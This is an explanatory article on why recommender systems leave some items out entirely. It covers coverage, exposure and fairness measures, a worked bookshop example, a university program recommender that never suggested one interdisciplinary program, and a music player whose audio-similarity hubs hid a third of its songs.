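# Why some items are never recommended: coverage, bias and fairness in recommender systems

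## How recommenders choose items and how exclusion is measured

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for each person from a catalogue too large to browse. Online shops use these systems to suggest products, streaming services to suggest songs and films, and job sites to suggest vacancies. The catalogue holds n items, and each list has room for K of them. K is small because screens are small, and Rampisela (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, gives its usual range as 1 to 20.

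Any one list therefore leaves out most of the catalogue, as it is meant to. But it is a problem when an item is missing from every user's list, because its maker reaches no audience through the system and people who would have liked it may never find out that it exists. Researchers have documented such gaps in higher education, online courses, music, film, research papers, short video and local businesses.

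### From catalogue to list

Large recommender systems choose items in stages, and Google's *Recommendation systems overview* describes three. First, candidate generation uses a fast, rough method to narrow the catalogue. On YouTube, this reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower model then scores each candidate for the user. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order to serve other aims, such as diversity, fairness and monetisation (*E2E-GRec*, 2025). The system shows the top K items and drops the rest.

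An item dropped from the candidate pool at an early stage cannot return at a later one. In *Decision4Rec* (2026), a trained recommender passed its top 30 candidates to a re-ranker. Those 30 included the item the user took next for only 11.9 to 23.4% of users, depending on the dataset, so the re-ranker could not have put the right item first for the rest.

Recommenders often compute the score with simple arithmetic. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) analyses a broad class of recommenders that represent each user and each item by an embedding, which is a list of numbers. To score an item for a user, the system multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If a reader's embedding is (3, 1) and a book's is (2, 1), the score is 3×2 + 1×1 = 7. A second book at (1, 3) scores 3×1 + 1×3 = 6 and ranks lower. In a real system the lists are longer, and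 training sets the numbers so that the scores fit past ratings, clicks or purchases.

An invented bookshop with six books and four readers illustrates what happens at the cut. Each reader gets a list of two books, and the scores that put a book on a list are in bold.

| Book | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average score | Times shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (novel) | **95** | **92** | **90** | **91** | 92 | 4 |
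| B (novel) | **90** | **88** | 60 | 55 | 73 | 2 |
| C (novel) | 89 | 87 | 85 | 83 | 86 | 0 |
| D (poetry) | 40 | 35 | **86** | 52 | 53 | 1 |
| E (poetry) | 30 | 45 | 50 | **84** | 52 | 1 |
| F (poetry) | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 28 | 0 |

Book C has the second-highest average score in the shop, but nobody sees it because it ranks third for every reader, one point short of the list each time. The cut depends only on rank, so C is excluded just as it would be if it had scored zero for everyone. If the scores don't change, C will never appear, however often the four readers return.

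### Popularity bias and the feedback loop

Recommenders score items using past behaviour, which is uneven because some products are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised than others. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*, call this the natural bias in the data and point out that recommending popular things is not unfair in itself; newspapers, for example, have long printed bestseller lists.

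Popularity bias means recommending popular items more, and others less, than users' interests warrant, though some researchers count any emphasis on popular items as bias and others apply the term to the lopsided data. Klimashevskaia and colleagues would reserve it for cases where the focus on popular items limits the system's value or harms somebody. Under their definition, critics have to name the harm, which is good practice, but harm is much harder to measure than how often items appear. They also describe a large field test at a North American retailer, where the recommender raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular products more, and the overall diversity of sales fell.

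After the lists go out, the system learns from how readers react to them. Readers can buy A because they saw it, but nobody can click on C because it wasn't shown. When the shop retrains its model, it has new data on A from four readers and none on C, so the model has no new reason to rank C higher. This is a feedback loop, in which unshown items gather no data and so stay unshown.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated two years of such a loop. They started from real Amazon purchase records, ran eight recommenders with lists of 20 items, and retrained each one every month on what the simulated shoppers had bought. They also varied how often shoppers picked from the list rather than choosing for themselves. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every item sells equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for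 all sales. With the SpectralCF recommender, the index was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. In one example with the same recommender, raising the share of followed recommendations from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%.

Concentration hardly changed with listening records from Last.fm, a music service. An older method, which recommends items similar to those a user already consumed, even shifted some attention towards lesser-known artists. So the strength of the loop depends on the algorithm and the market. The shoppers were also simulated, and even their independent choices favoured popular items, since 40% of the items they considered came from the current bestsellers.

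A feedback loop can also do good by bringing an excellent item to more people. But it is hard to tell whether an item is popular because of its quality or because the system recommended it, according to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies.

### Counting what is missing

The simplest measure of exclusion is observed coverage, which is the number of distinct items across all the lists the system produced for a given set of users, divided by n. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022) describes the same quantity as the union of all lists from a measurement period. In the bookshop, the union is A, B, D and E, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%.

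Coverage counts an item fully even if it appears on only one list, a weakness that *Alleviating the recommendation bias via rank aggregation* (2020) also points out. Book A, on four lists, and book D, on one, each add one book to the count. If the shop grew to a million readers and every newcomer shared Ana's taste, A would appear on a million lists and D still on one, but coverage would remain 67%.

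Exposure addresses this by measuring how often and how prominently the system shows an item. The simplest version counts appearances, as in the last column of the table. More detailed versions give less weight to lower positions because people look at them less. One common weighting gives first place a weight of 1 and second place 0.63.

To turn exposure counts into one number, researchers often use the Gini index again. Line up the items from least to most shown, call the j-th item's exposure x_j, and compute

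G = Σ (2j − n − 1) · x_j / (n · Σ x_j).

The bookshop's ordered exposures are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the multipliers are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. The products add up to 26. Dividing by 6 books times 8 slots gives an index of 26/48, or 0.54. With the position discount, the index rises to 0.61 because A always takes the top spot.

Coverage and inequality can both be high. *Sensory-Aware Sequential Recommendation via Review-Distilled Representations* (2026) reports a base model that put 83% of the catalogue on at least one list of ten but had a Gini index of 0.78, so most of the items it recommended appeared very rarely.

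Coverage by category is the share of items in each category that appear at least once. Two of the three novels and two of the three poetry books appeared, so coverage is 67% for both categories. Average exposure is 2 appearances per novel and 0.67 per poetry book, where an even split would give every book 1.33. The shop seems to favour novels by this measure, even though one novel, C, never appeared. Subtopic coverage is a looser measure, the share of categories with at least one item recommended, and here it is 100%.

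These figures don't show whether C or F could ever be recommended. Reachability is the share of the catalogue that some possible user input could bring onto a list, whether or not anyone gives that input. Dean and colleagues count an item as reachable for a user if some permitted change to that user's ratings would get it recommended, and they call the share of items that at least one user can reach the "availability" of items. Finding out whether an item is reachable requires examining the scoring rule, which the finished lists don't contain. C missed by a point for four readers with different tastes, so a fifth reader might well see it. The table has no evidence either way about F. For systems that choose partly at random, *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) replaces the yes or no with the highest probability of being recommended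 that a user could secure for the item.

Testing for reachability requires no assumptions about how people behave, but an item can pass because of an input that no user will ever give. The test still helps in choosing a remedy. More users, or more varied ones, may lead the system to recommend a reachable item it has not shown before, but an unreachable item will not be recommended until someone changes the system.

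### What chance alone would leave out

A coverage of 67% sounds poor until one asks what four lists of two could have achieved. Suppose every item is equally likely to fill each slot. A list then holds K different items drawn at random from n, and a given item gets onto it with probability K/n. It misses the list with probability 1 − K/n. If m lists come from separate, independent draws, the probabilities of missing multiply, and the item misses all of them with probability

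(1 − K/n)^m.

The same expression gives the even-exposure baseline, which is the share of the catalogue expected to go unseen by chance. For the bookshop it is (1 − 2/6)^4 = 16/81, or 20%, which is about 1.2 books. The shop left out two. Across all possible random lists, two or more books are left out about one time in three, so the count of missing books is no evidence against the shop. The scores are evidence against it, because C falls one point short four times in a row.

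In larger samples, chance cannot explain why so many items are never recommended. One of Rampisela's experiments used Last.fm data with 1,859 users, 2,823 items and lists of ten. Random recommendations would be expected to miss 0.14% of the catalogue, or about four items. The most accurate recommender tested covered 43% of the catalogue, and the one with the widest reach covered 68%. One that gave each user the most popular items they had not yet heard covered less than 1%.

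If an auditor had collected only 100 of those lists of ten, they would contain 1,000 slots, so coverage could not exceed 35% even if no item appeared twice. Under the random baseline, 70% of the catalogue would go unseen, so a reported coverage of 30% would match what random lists produce. With all 1,859 lists, the same 30% would mean that the system left out nearly 2,000 items that random lists would have included. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without m, K and n.

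The formula also requires each list to be a separate draw. If a system returns the same list for twenty identical queries, those results count as one list.

Random lists have very high coverage but are useless to readers, so the random baseline should not be used as a target. For this reason, *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (2019) proposes "correct coverage", which counts an item only if the system recommended it and at least one user clicked on it.

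### Three standards of fair exposure

Item fairness means that items, or the people who provide them, receive a justified share of exposure. Researchers have given three accounts of what justifies a share.

The simplest fairness standard is equal exposure. The bookshop has eight slots and six books, so each book should appear 1.33 times. This standard is meant to be fair to providers, since an artist earns nothing from a song that nobody hears. It also doesn't require the system to judge quality, which it may do badly. However, Rampisela observes that if a film service pushed niche films at everyone, those films would gain exposure but viewers would be less satisfied.

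Others hold that exposure should follow merit or relevance. On this view, a blockbuster may appear more often than a niche film because more people want it, but a recruitment site is unfair to an applicant if it ranks them far below someone similarly qualified. If the average scores in the table stand for merit, C should get about 1.8 of the eight slots and F about 0.6. However, scores are an unreliable measure of merit because they come from past clicks, which depend on past exposure. An item that has rarely been shown will therefore tend to look undeserving. Test data have a similar problem, since evaluators usually treat an item that a user never rated as irrelevant to that user.

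A guaranteed minimum requires each item to appear at least a set number of times but leaves most of the ranking alone. One version sets this number by dividing the total appearances evenly among the items and rounding down. In the bookshop, the minimum is one appearance, and four of the six books meet it. The reason for a minimum is that nobody can learn whether an item is good until somebody has seen it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) makes the related argument that when a system is unsure what a user will like, more varied lists can improve its learning and spread exposure more fairly.

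The treatment of C is unfair by all three standards, and giving it B's place on Ana's list would lower the total of 716 points by only one. The standards differ on F. Equal exposure would show it as often as A, while merit would show it roughly once in every two rounds of lists. A minimum of one appearance in each round would lower the total by a larger but tolerable amount. The smallest loss that fits F in without pushing another book down to zero is 56 points, about 8% of the total, and comes from replacing A with F on Dev's list. Whether F's author is entitled to a place despite that loss is a moral question that can't be settled with a metric.

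### Faults in the metrics

Rampisela examined eight measures of how evenly individual items share exposure and found faults in all of them. The most common fault is that a measure cannot reach the ends of its scale. The Gini index, for example, nominally runs from 0 to 1. The bookshop's eight slots cannot divide evenly among six books, so the best possible result is four books shown once and two shown twice, which gives 0.17. The worst result, showing everybody the same two books, gives 0.67. The shop's 0.54 is therefore three quarters of the way from the best achievable value to the worst, although it is near the middle of the nominal scale. Rampisela proposes rescaling each measure between its achievable limits wherever a formula for those limits exists. The correction matters most when the catalogue is small or the slots are few, and is slight for large catalogues with many lists.

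Other faults are worse. Entropy, which measures how uniform the exposure is, uses the logarithm of each item's share of the slots. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the original form of the measure cannot be computed if even one item is never shown. In Rampisela's main comparison, it failed for every recommender on every dataset. The measure based on a guaranteed minimum gives a meaningless result when there are fewer slots than items. The minimum then rounds down to zero, so every item meets it and the system gets a perfect score whatever it recommends, as it would in the imaginary audit of 100 lists.

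The same recommender can look fairly good, very poor or almost perfectly fair, depending on the measure used. For one recommender on the Last.fm data, coverage was 0.68 and Jain's index, which engineers devised for sharing capacity in computer networks, was 0.13, both on a scale where 1 is fairest. A measure that compares each item's exposure with random exposure was 0.00002, where 0 is perfectly fair. Most of the measures ranked recommenders fairly similarly, so they are safer for comparing recommenders than for grading one. Measures that combine relevance and exposure into one score did not solve the problem. Several stayed close to "fairest" almost regardless of the lists, and Rampisela advises measuring relevance and exposure separately.

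Group averages are also flawed because they can hide inequality between individuals, which the thesis demonstrates with users rather than items. Two groups of users received recommendations of similar average quality, and the Gini index between the groups was only 0.037, but it was 0.446 across the 912 individuals in those groups.

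## A university program recommender that never suggested a one-program category

TopProRec (Top Program Recommender) helps students decide what to study. Hill, Goo and Agarwal (2025) built it from the catalogue of California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), as they describe in *Recommending the right academic programs*. The data covered 84 programs, including all the majors, interdisciplinary minors and the business school's concentrations. A student picks some interests, and the tool returns a ranked list of seven programs.

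In a trial, the tool produced 65 lists, and 21 of the 84 programs appeared on none of them. Hill and colleagues also counted recommendations by college. One program belonged to no single college, so it was the only one in a category called Interdisciplinary Programs, which received no recommendations.

Popularity bias and feedback loops can't be the cause, because TopProRec doesn't learn from what earlier students chose. Hill and colleagues call the system "practically unbiased" because one user's recommendations don't depend on another's. That independence rules out a feedback loop, but a scoring rule can still favour the same programs every time. The paper's appendix gives keyword counts for every program, so anyone can work out which list a given set of interests would produce.

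### From course descriptions to a list of seven

Hill and colleagues started with 4,251 course descriptions, each no longer than 50 words. They ran the descriptions through BERTopic, an open-source program that finds themes in a collection of texts. BERTopic turns each description into an embedding, groups descriptions whose embeddings lie close together, and picks out the words most typical of each group. It can also set aside descriptions that fit no group.

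The researchers set the number of groups at 30 and kept the top 20 keywords from each. A student sees each group as a word cloud, in which more typical words are larger, and selects up to eight clouds. The tool doesn't ask for grades, test scores or personal details.

Unlike chatbots that suggest universities, TopProRec ranks programs with a formula simple enough to check by hand. For each keyword in a chosen cloud, it looks through all the courses a program's students can take, and adds one point for every course whose description contains the keyword. It then divides the points by the number of courses:

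matches per course = total keyword matches / number of courses.

The tool sorts the programs by this figure and shows the top seven. It rescales the figures so that the first program gets 100. Hill and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary student who selects five clouds.

| Rank | Program | Displayed score | Matches | Courses | Matches per course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data Science | 100.0 | 113 | 21 | 5.381 |
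| 2 | Bioinformatics | 99.9 | 86 | 16 | 5.375 |
| 3 | Industrial Engineering | 99.5 | 546 | 102 | 5.353 |
| 4 | Management and Human Resources | 96.9 | 73 | 14 | 5.214 |
| 5 | Manufacturing Engineering | 94.5 | 585 | 115 | 5.087 |
| 6 | Industrial Technology | 92.9 | 135 | 27 | 5.000 |
| 7 | Computer Science | 86.8 | 822 | 176 | 4.670 |

Dividing by the number of courses keeps large programs from ranking high just because of their size. Environmental Management and Protection has 224 courses, more than any other program, and the appendix lists 426 matches for it across these five clouds. Ranked by total matches, it would place seventh, and Data Science would fall far outside the list. Environmental Management and Protection has only 1.9 matches per course.

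The gap between seventh and eighth place can be very small. Information Systems has 56 matches over 12 courses, or 4.667 per course, so it misses the list by 0.003. The student sees Computer Science, with a score of 86.8, but not Information Systems, which would have scored 86.7.

### Why 21 missing programs are too many

Each list shows seven of the 84 programs, or one in twelve. Under the even-exposure baseline, a program would miss all 65 lists with probability (11/12)^65, or about 0.35%, so the expected number of missing programs is about 0.3. The actual number was 21, which puts observed coverage at 63/84, or 75%.

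Some students received identical lists, so only 59 of the 65 were distinct. Counting 59 lists instead of 65 raises the expected number of missing programs to 0.5, which makes no practical difference.

The lists also overlapped more than random ones would. Hill and colleagues report a "personalization" score of 0.77, which is 1 minus the average similarity between two students' lists. For lists of seven, that similarity is the share of programs they have in common, so two students had an average of 1.6 programs in common. Random lists from all 84 programs would share about 0.6. Random lists would share 1.6 if the catalogue had only about 30 programs. The researchers describe 0.77 as high, and most students got a unique list, but the tool drew mostly from the same few dozen programs.

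Hill and colleagues suggest that the interdisciplinary category was never recommended "probably" because it contains only one program. Size does affect how often a category comes up. If the 455 slots in the 65 lists were split evenly among programs, a category of ten programs would appear about 54 times and a category of one about five times. But under the even-exposure baseline, a one-program category has only a 0.35% chance of never appearing, the same chance as any individual program.

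Their explanation works better if we take the missing programs as given. The tool never suggested a quarter of all programs, so a category containing one program picked at random would have a one in four chance of being missed. For a category of three, the chance that all three would be missing is about 1 in 70. Size therefore helps explain why the gap showed up as an empty category here and not in a large college, but it doesn't explain why the tool passed over so many programs.

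Whether a category is empty also depends on how the university classifies its programs. Cal Poly's *2026-2028 Catalog* says the colleges of Liberal Arts and Engineering offer the program jointly. If Hill and colleagues had counted it under Engineering, every category would have had some recommendations, but students would still not have seen the program recommended.

### The program that was left out

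The missing program is Liberal Arts and Engineering Studies, or LAES. According to Cal Poly's *Prospective Students* page, it is for people whose interests "do not fit neatly into any one major". Each student combines a concentration in engineering with one in the liberal arts and plans a curriculum with the program's directors. The page lists audio engineering, game design, animatronics and film production among the careers LAES can lead to.

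Students cannot apply to LAES from school. They have to enter Cal Poly in another major and switch after their first year, so they need to hear about the program once they are there. When LAES had about 30 students, Benjy Egel wrote about it for the student newspaper *Mustang News* and profiled two people who had each found it through an adviser. One was an unhappy mechanical engineering student, and the other was a general engineering student who liked writing.

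A school-leaver loses little by not seeing LAES, which takes no direct applicants. But Hill and colleagues also designed TopProRec for students who want to change programs, and for them LAES is an easily overlooked option.

Curriculum size doesn't explain the omission either. LAES has 82 courses in the data, close to the paper's average of about 75. In the example ranking, programs with 14, 16 and 21 courses took three of the top four places, and programs with 102 and 115 courses also made the list.

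### A broad curriculum and an average score

A more likely explanation is the program's breadth. TopProRec averages a program's score over all its courses, so courses outside a student's chosen interests lower it. This explanation is an inference from the keyword counts, and Hill and colleagues don't propose it.

Suppose half of a program's courses are in engineering and half are in the arts. A student picks technical clouds, and the engineering courses average two matches each while the arts courses average none. The mixed program then scores 1, and a program made up entirely of those engineering courses scores 2. If the student picks arts clouds instead, a program made up entirely of the arts courses outscores the mixed one in the same way. If the student picks both kinds, the mixed program can at best tie with the higher-scoring of the two specialized programs, because the average of its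 two halves can't be higher than the better half.

The appendix shows this happening to LAES. A student might choose cloud 13, whose keywords are most frequent in Journalism and in Art and Design, and cloud 19, whose keywords are most frequent in Computer Science. A student who wants to combine media and computing is close to the kind LAES was set up for. These are some of the resulting scores, in matches per course.

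| Rank | Program | Cloud 13 | Cloud 19 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Journalism | 1.91 | 0.24 | 2.15 |
| 2 | Graphic Communication | 1.43 | 0.60 | 2.03 |
| 3 | Computer Science | 0.29 | 1.69 | 1.98 |
| 7 | Agricultural Communication | 0.89 | 0.43 | 1.32 |
| 9 | LAES | 0.43 | 0.78 | 1.21 |

Journalism comes first although it has little to do with computing, and Computer Science comes third although it has little to do with media. The formula adds up the two clouds and gives no credit for covering both, so a very strong match on one makes up for a weak match on the other.

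For students who choose a single cloud, LAES reaches the top seven for only one of the 30, cloud 7, which mostly matches music courses. It ranks sixth there, with 0.11 matches per course against 2.83 for Music, and would appear with a score of 4 out of 100. For cloud 19 it ranks eighth, just behind Economics. In the paper's example it ranks 17th of 84, ahead of four fifths of the catalogue. LAES is like book C in the bookshop, which scored well with all four readers but never appeared on a list.

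LAES does come up for a suitable mix of interests. If a student chooses clouds 3, 7, 13, 19 and 21, which best match courses in Graphic Communication, Music, Journalism, Computer Science and construction, LAES ranks seventh, ahead of Software Engineering by 2.768 to 2.766.

Text search researchers have met the same difficulty with long documents. Na (2015), in *Two-Stage Document Length Normalization for Information Retrieval*, distinguishes documents that are long because they use more words to say the same thing from those that are long because they cover more topics. Dividing word counts by length sensibly corrects for wordiness but penalises broad documents too much. Na corrects for the two separately, with a milder penalty for breadth, and this produced small but statistically significant improvements in search results. TopProRec divides once by the number of courses, so it treats a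 program that covers two fields like one that offers twice as many courses in the same field.

Newer search systems that compare embeddings have a related weakness. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that these systems scored a sentence containing the relevant evidence higher on its own than when it was followed by the rest of its document. The paper attributes this to compressing a whole text into one embedding, often by averaging. This supports the idea that averaging can hide a good match, though TopProRec averages keyword counts rather than embeddings.

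Changing the division would help some programs at the expense of others. One older correction that Na describes adds the average document length to each document's own length before dividing. In the example ranking, adding the average of 75 courses to every program's count would raise LAES from 17th to eighth, one place short of the list. Four larger programs in electrical, software, computer and mechanical engineering would replace Data Science, Bioinformatics, Management and Human Resources, and Industrial Technology, which all have 27 courses or fewer. Reserving a place for a program that covers several of the chosen clouds would help LAES more directly, but it would push out one of the student's seven best matches, and nobody has tested it.

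Breadth probably doesn't explain all 21 missing programs. A proper test would measure how varied each program's courses are and check whether the more varied programs were missing more often. For some narrow programs, the students' choices are a simpler explanation.

### Why 98.8% reachability produced 75% coverage

To judge whether TopProRec treats programs fairly, Hill and colleagues used the trial and also checked whether each program could appear for some selection of clouds. They found that 83 of the 84 programs (98.8%) could. Their abstract's claim that the system can achieve "98% program coverage" is based on this figure, which measures reachability in the terms used here. The observed coverage in the trial was 75%.

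The two figures are compatible. With 30 clouds and up to eight choices, a student can make about 8.7 million different selections, and a program is reachable if it ranks in the top seven for just one of them. The trial sampled at most 65 selections, and real students don't choose clouds at random. The most popular clouds were each chosen by 25 participants, and nobody chose cloud 30.

That last detail may have been enough to keep some programs from being recommended. Consumer Packaging ranks first of all 84 programs for cloud 30, with 2.67 matches per course, and Packaging Technology ranks second. Their next-best clouds give them far fewer matches. A student only has to choose cloud 30 to reach either program, but no student in the trial did. If nobody in the trial was interested in packaging, leaving those programs out was correct.

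Participants may well have had the mixed interests that LAES caters for, but the scoring rule would usually have ranked specialised programs above it. With more participants, the system would recommend Consumer Packaging as soon as one of them chose cloud 30, but it would recommend LAES only if someone chose one of the combinations in which it narrowly makes the list.

Hill and colleagues name Plant Sciences as the only program that can't appear, but in their appendix, Agricultural and Environmental Plant Sciences has 217 matches over 85 courses for cloud 24, the highest rate of any program. A student who chose only that cloud would see it ranked first. Either the reachability test used slightly different data or the paper names the wrong program. The effect on the total is tiny, but a university shouldn't rely on the paper to identify which program needs help.

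### How the choice of clouds limits what students can see

The number of clouds on the screen has a large effect on reachability. Hill and colleagues varied the number of clouds offered (10 to 30), the number users chose (one to six), the number of keywords in each cloud (5 to 20), and the number of programs in each list (three to seven). For each combination of settings, they generated the list for every possible selection of clouds.

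Reachability ranged from 16.7% (14 programs) to 100%. It was lowest with ten clouds offered, six chosen, 15 keywords per cloud and three programs shown, and highest with 30 clouds offered, one chosen, five keywords per cloud and seven programs shown. With ten clouds offered, it never exceeded 66.7%.

Choosing more clouds helped when there were many to choose from but hurt when there were few, probably because the selections overlapped. Any two selections of six clouds from ten share at least two clouds and usually more, so they produce similar totals and the same programs are recommended repeatedly. The 210 possible selections of six clouds produce 630 recommendations, at three programs per list, and these included only 14 different programs.

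Adding keywords to each cloud had a less consistent effect, improving reachability in some settings and reducing it in others. To keep reachability above 90%, Hill and colleagues recommend offering 25 to 30 clouds, having students choose three to six, and listing five to seven programs.

Each additional cloud gives students more to read, and 30 clouds of 20 keywords already contain 600 entries. In the survey after the trial, 85% of respondents said it was easy to pick interesting clouds, and most of the rest were neutral, so 30 seems manageable. Hill and colleagues didn't test a larger number.

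Even 30 clouds contain at most 600 of the 19,283 keywords the researchers extracted from the course descriptions, or about 3%. The rest have no effect on the ranking, so a program whose distinctive words aren't in any cloud can be ranked only on words it shares with other programs.

One participant, an art and design student, noticed this and wrote that few of the clouds described that program, suggesting that they be expanded so that each major was represented. The keyword counts support this observation. Art and Design is in the top seven for only one cloud, number 13, where it ranks second to Journalism. It has almost as many matches for cloud 1 as for cloud 13, but other programs, such as Comparative Ethnic Studies and History, have far more matches per course for cloud 1. A student who loves art but overlooks cloud 13 therefore has little chance of seeing the program.

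In *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024) studied a related problem in systems that ask users which topics they like before recommending items. Users rate some topics much more often than others, so a system that learns from the answers without correcting for this misjudges what users want. No public dataset recorded such answers, so the researchers sorted 1,000 songs into artificial topics and simulated the answers from 15,400 users' ratings of those songs.

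With 25 topics, a standard model's predictions of users' topic ratings were off by an average of 1.30 points. When the researchers gave more weight to ratings that were less likely to have been recorded, the error fell to 0.83. They argue that uncorrected errors at this stage make the later recommendations favour over-represented items even more. Their tables show prediction accuracy but not which songs went unrecommended. Unlike that model, TopProRec learns nothing from the answers, so reweighting wouldn't help it. Its problem is which clouds it offers, and the remedy would be to add clouds for programs that do badly on the existing ones.

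### What students thought was missing

Participants' replies about their recommendations were mostly favourable. Of those who answered, 98.1% said that at least one recommended program matched their interests, though this is easy to achieve with a list of seven. The list included the current program of 46.3% of them, whereas a random list would include any given program only 8.3% of the time. TopProRec is therefore much better than chance at finding programs that suit people, even though some participants studied at other colleges and, as Hill and colleagues point out, not everyone chooses a major out of interest.

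About three quarters said the list contained a program they hadn't considered. Hill and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool can lead students to unexpected options, which is what LAES would most need from it.

However, 57.4% said that a program they would consider, other than their current one, was missing. The percentages fit 54 respondents, which would make this 31 people. Some of these gaps are unavoidable, since a student who would consider ten programs can't see them all in a list of seven. The survey results don't show which programs people missed, so we can't tell from them whether anyone wanted LAES. But since nearly everyone also found something they liked, satisfaction with a list is poor evidence that it left out nothing of value.

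Hill and colleagues at least report enough to reveal the problem. *A Hybrid Agent-Based Framework for Intelligent Academic Program Recommendation in Engineering Education* (Jawad, 2026) tests a recommender for seven programs by comparing the similarity score of its top choice with the average score of programs picked at random. The top choice scored 0.124 higher on average across three example profiles. But the system always chooses the program with the highest score, which can't be lower than the average, so the test would give a favourable result even if the system never recommended one of the seven programs. Jawad doesn't report how often the system recommended each program across the 100 invented student profiles in the evaluation.

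The TopProRec trial also has limits. The paper gives the number of participants as 64 in one place and 65 in others. All were already at college, and only five were in their first year, so the trial included no school-leavers choosing a program for the first time. They were volunteers from 39 majors, and 14 came from other local colleges. A different group would have chosen different clouds, which would have changed the list of 21 missing programs.

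The tool may sometimes recommend LAES, even though it appeared in none of the 65 lists. If the tool recommended it to 4.5% of students, roughly half the 8.3% expected from an even split, about one in twenty trials of this size would still include no LAES recommendations. Cal Poly could get a better estimate without another survey by recording which clouds students choose and running those selections through the existing keyword counts.

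## A radio station's music player that left out a third of its songs

The music player on FM4 Soundpark, an Austrian website, did not use data on what other people listened to, just as TopProRec did not use earlier students' choices. About a third of the site's songs still never appeared among its recommendations. They were left out because of the way distances work when software compares thousands of recordings, not because of breadth.

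FM4, a public radio station that is part of the national broadcaster, ORF, launched Soundpark in 2001 so that musicians could upload songs for anyone to hear and download for free. By 2010 the site had about 11,000 songs by 5,000 artists. New songs went on the front page and later moved into an archive, where few visitors looked for them.

Researchers at the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence built a player to bring the archive back into use. It suggested five songs similar to the one playing. *FM4 Soundpark* (Gasser and Flexer, 2009) reports that the site had too few active users for recommendations based on listening habits, and that artists supplied little information beyond one or two genres from a list of six. The player therefore compared the recordings themselves, so popularity bias and feedback loops cannot explain why it left out a third of the songs.

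### How the player compared songs

The software took two minutes from the middle of each song and cut them into overlapping slices of about 46 milliseconds. It described each slice with 20 numbers that summarise which frequencies are strong. These numbers capture timbre, the quality that makes a guitar sound different from a trumpet playing the same note. For each song, the software recorded the averages of the 20 numbers and how they varied together. This model ignores the order of the slices, so it captures much of a song's overall sound but very little of its melody.

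A formula then gave the distance between any two models, which is zero if they are identical and increases the more they differ. The player showed the five songs closest to the current one, as a list and as a small network of linked circles. Clicking one of the five brought up that song's own five closest songs, so a listener could browse the catalogue from song to song.

### How a song ends up on nobody's list

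The distance between two songs is the same in both directions, but one song can be another's nearest neighbour without the reverse being true. If four songs lie on a line at positions 0, 2, 3 and 4.5, and a player recommends only the song nearest to the one playing, it will never recommend the songs at 0 and 4.5, because neither is the nearest neighbour of any other song.

| Song | Position | Nearest song | Distance to it | Lists the song appears on |
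|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | X | 2 | 0 |
| X | 2 | Y | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 3 | X | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 4.5 | Y | 1.5 | 0 |

W's nearest song is X and Z's is Y, but X and Y are each other's nearest songs. X and Y each take two of the four places in the recommendation lists, leaving none for W or Z, so listeners can never reach those two songs by following recommendations.

A song that appears on very many lists is a hub, and a song that appears on none is an anti-hub. If songs lie on a line and each song's list contains only its nearest neighbour, a song can appear on at most two lists, one from each side. The limit rises to six on a flat surface and twelve in ordinary space, because a song can have neighbours in more directions. A timbre model has far more than three dimensions, so its hubs can be much larger.

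Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, showed how quickly the problem grows with the number of dimensions. They scattered 10,000 points at random, found each point's five nearest neighbours, and counted how often each point appeared in these lists. They then measured the skewness of the counts, which is near 0 when the counts spread evenly around the average and rises when a few points appear far more often than the rest. The skewness was 0.12 in three dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100.

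The hubs were the points near the centre. In three dimensions, a point's distance from the centre had almost no correlation with how often it appeared (−0.02), but in 100 dimensions the correlation was −0.87. In three dimensions, 10,000 points fill the space fairly densely, so even a point near the edge has close neighbours. In 100 dimensions, the space is almost empty and all the points are at roughly the same large distance from each other, so small differences in distance decide which ones rank first. Points near the centre are slightly closer to everything else, which puts points far from the centre at a disadvantage on every list.

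Whether hubs cause harm depends on how many dimensions the data actually use. Each Soundpark model contains 210 numbers, but many of them vary together. Flexer and Stevens (2017) estimate in *Mutual proximity graphs for improved reachability in music recommendation* that the songs occupy about 14 dimensions, and they note that hubs can cause harm with as few as nine.

Hubs are not necessarily typical or well-liked songs. People often hear no resemblance between a hub and the songs it is supposed to resemble. Different ways of modelling the same recordings also produce very different hubs, so a song's absence from the lists does not show that it is bad.

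### Where browsing leads

In *Limitations of interactive music recommendation based on audio content* (2010), Flexer, Gasser and Schnitzer examined the full catalogue of 7,665 songs as it stood in early 2008. They computed the five neighbours of every song, which gave them every list the player could produce. The result therefore measures reachability as well as coverage. Only 65.28% of the songs were on any list, which left out 2,661. Under the even-exposure baseline, about 50 would have been missing.

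The largest hub was on 419 lists, although the average song was on five. Another 23 songs were on more than 100 lists each.

The 65% figure overstates how much of the catalogue listeners are likely to find, because many songs appear only on the lists of songs that are themselves hard to find. The researchers also looked for groups of songs in which a listener could click from any song to any other. The largest group contained 29.11% of the catalogue, and the rest had only a few songs each. Gasser and Flexer had already found that nearly all routes led into the same core of songs and hardly any led out. From 98% of starting points, a listener who followed every link would reach between 2,306 and 2,669 songs, at most 35% of the catalogue.

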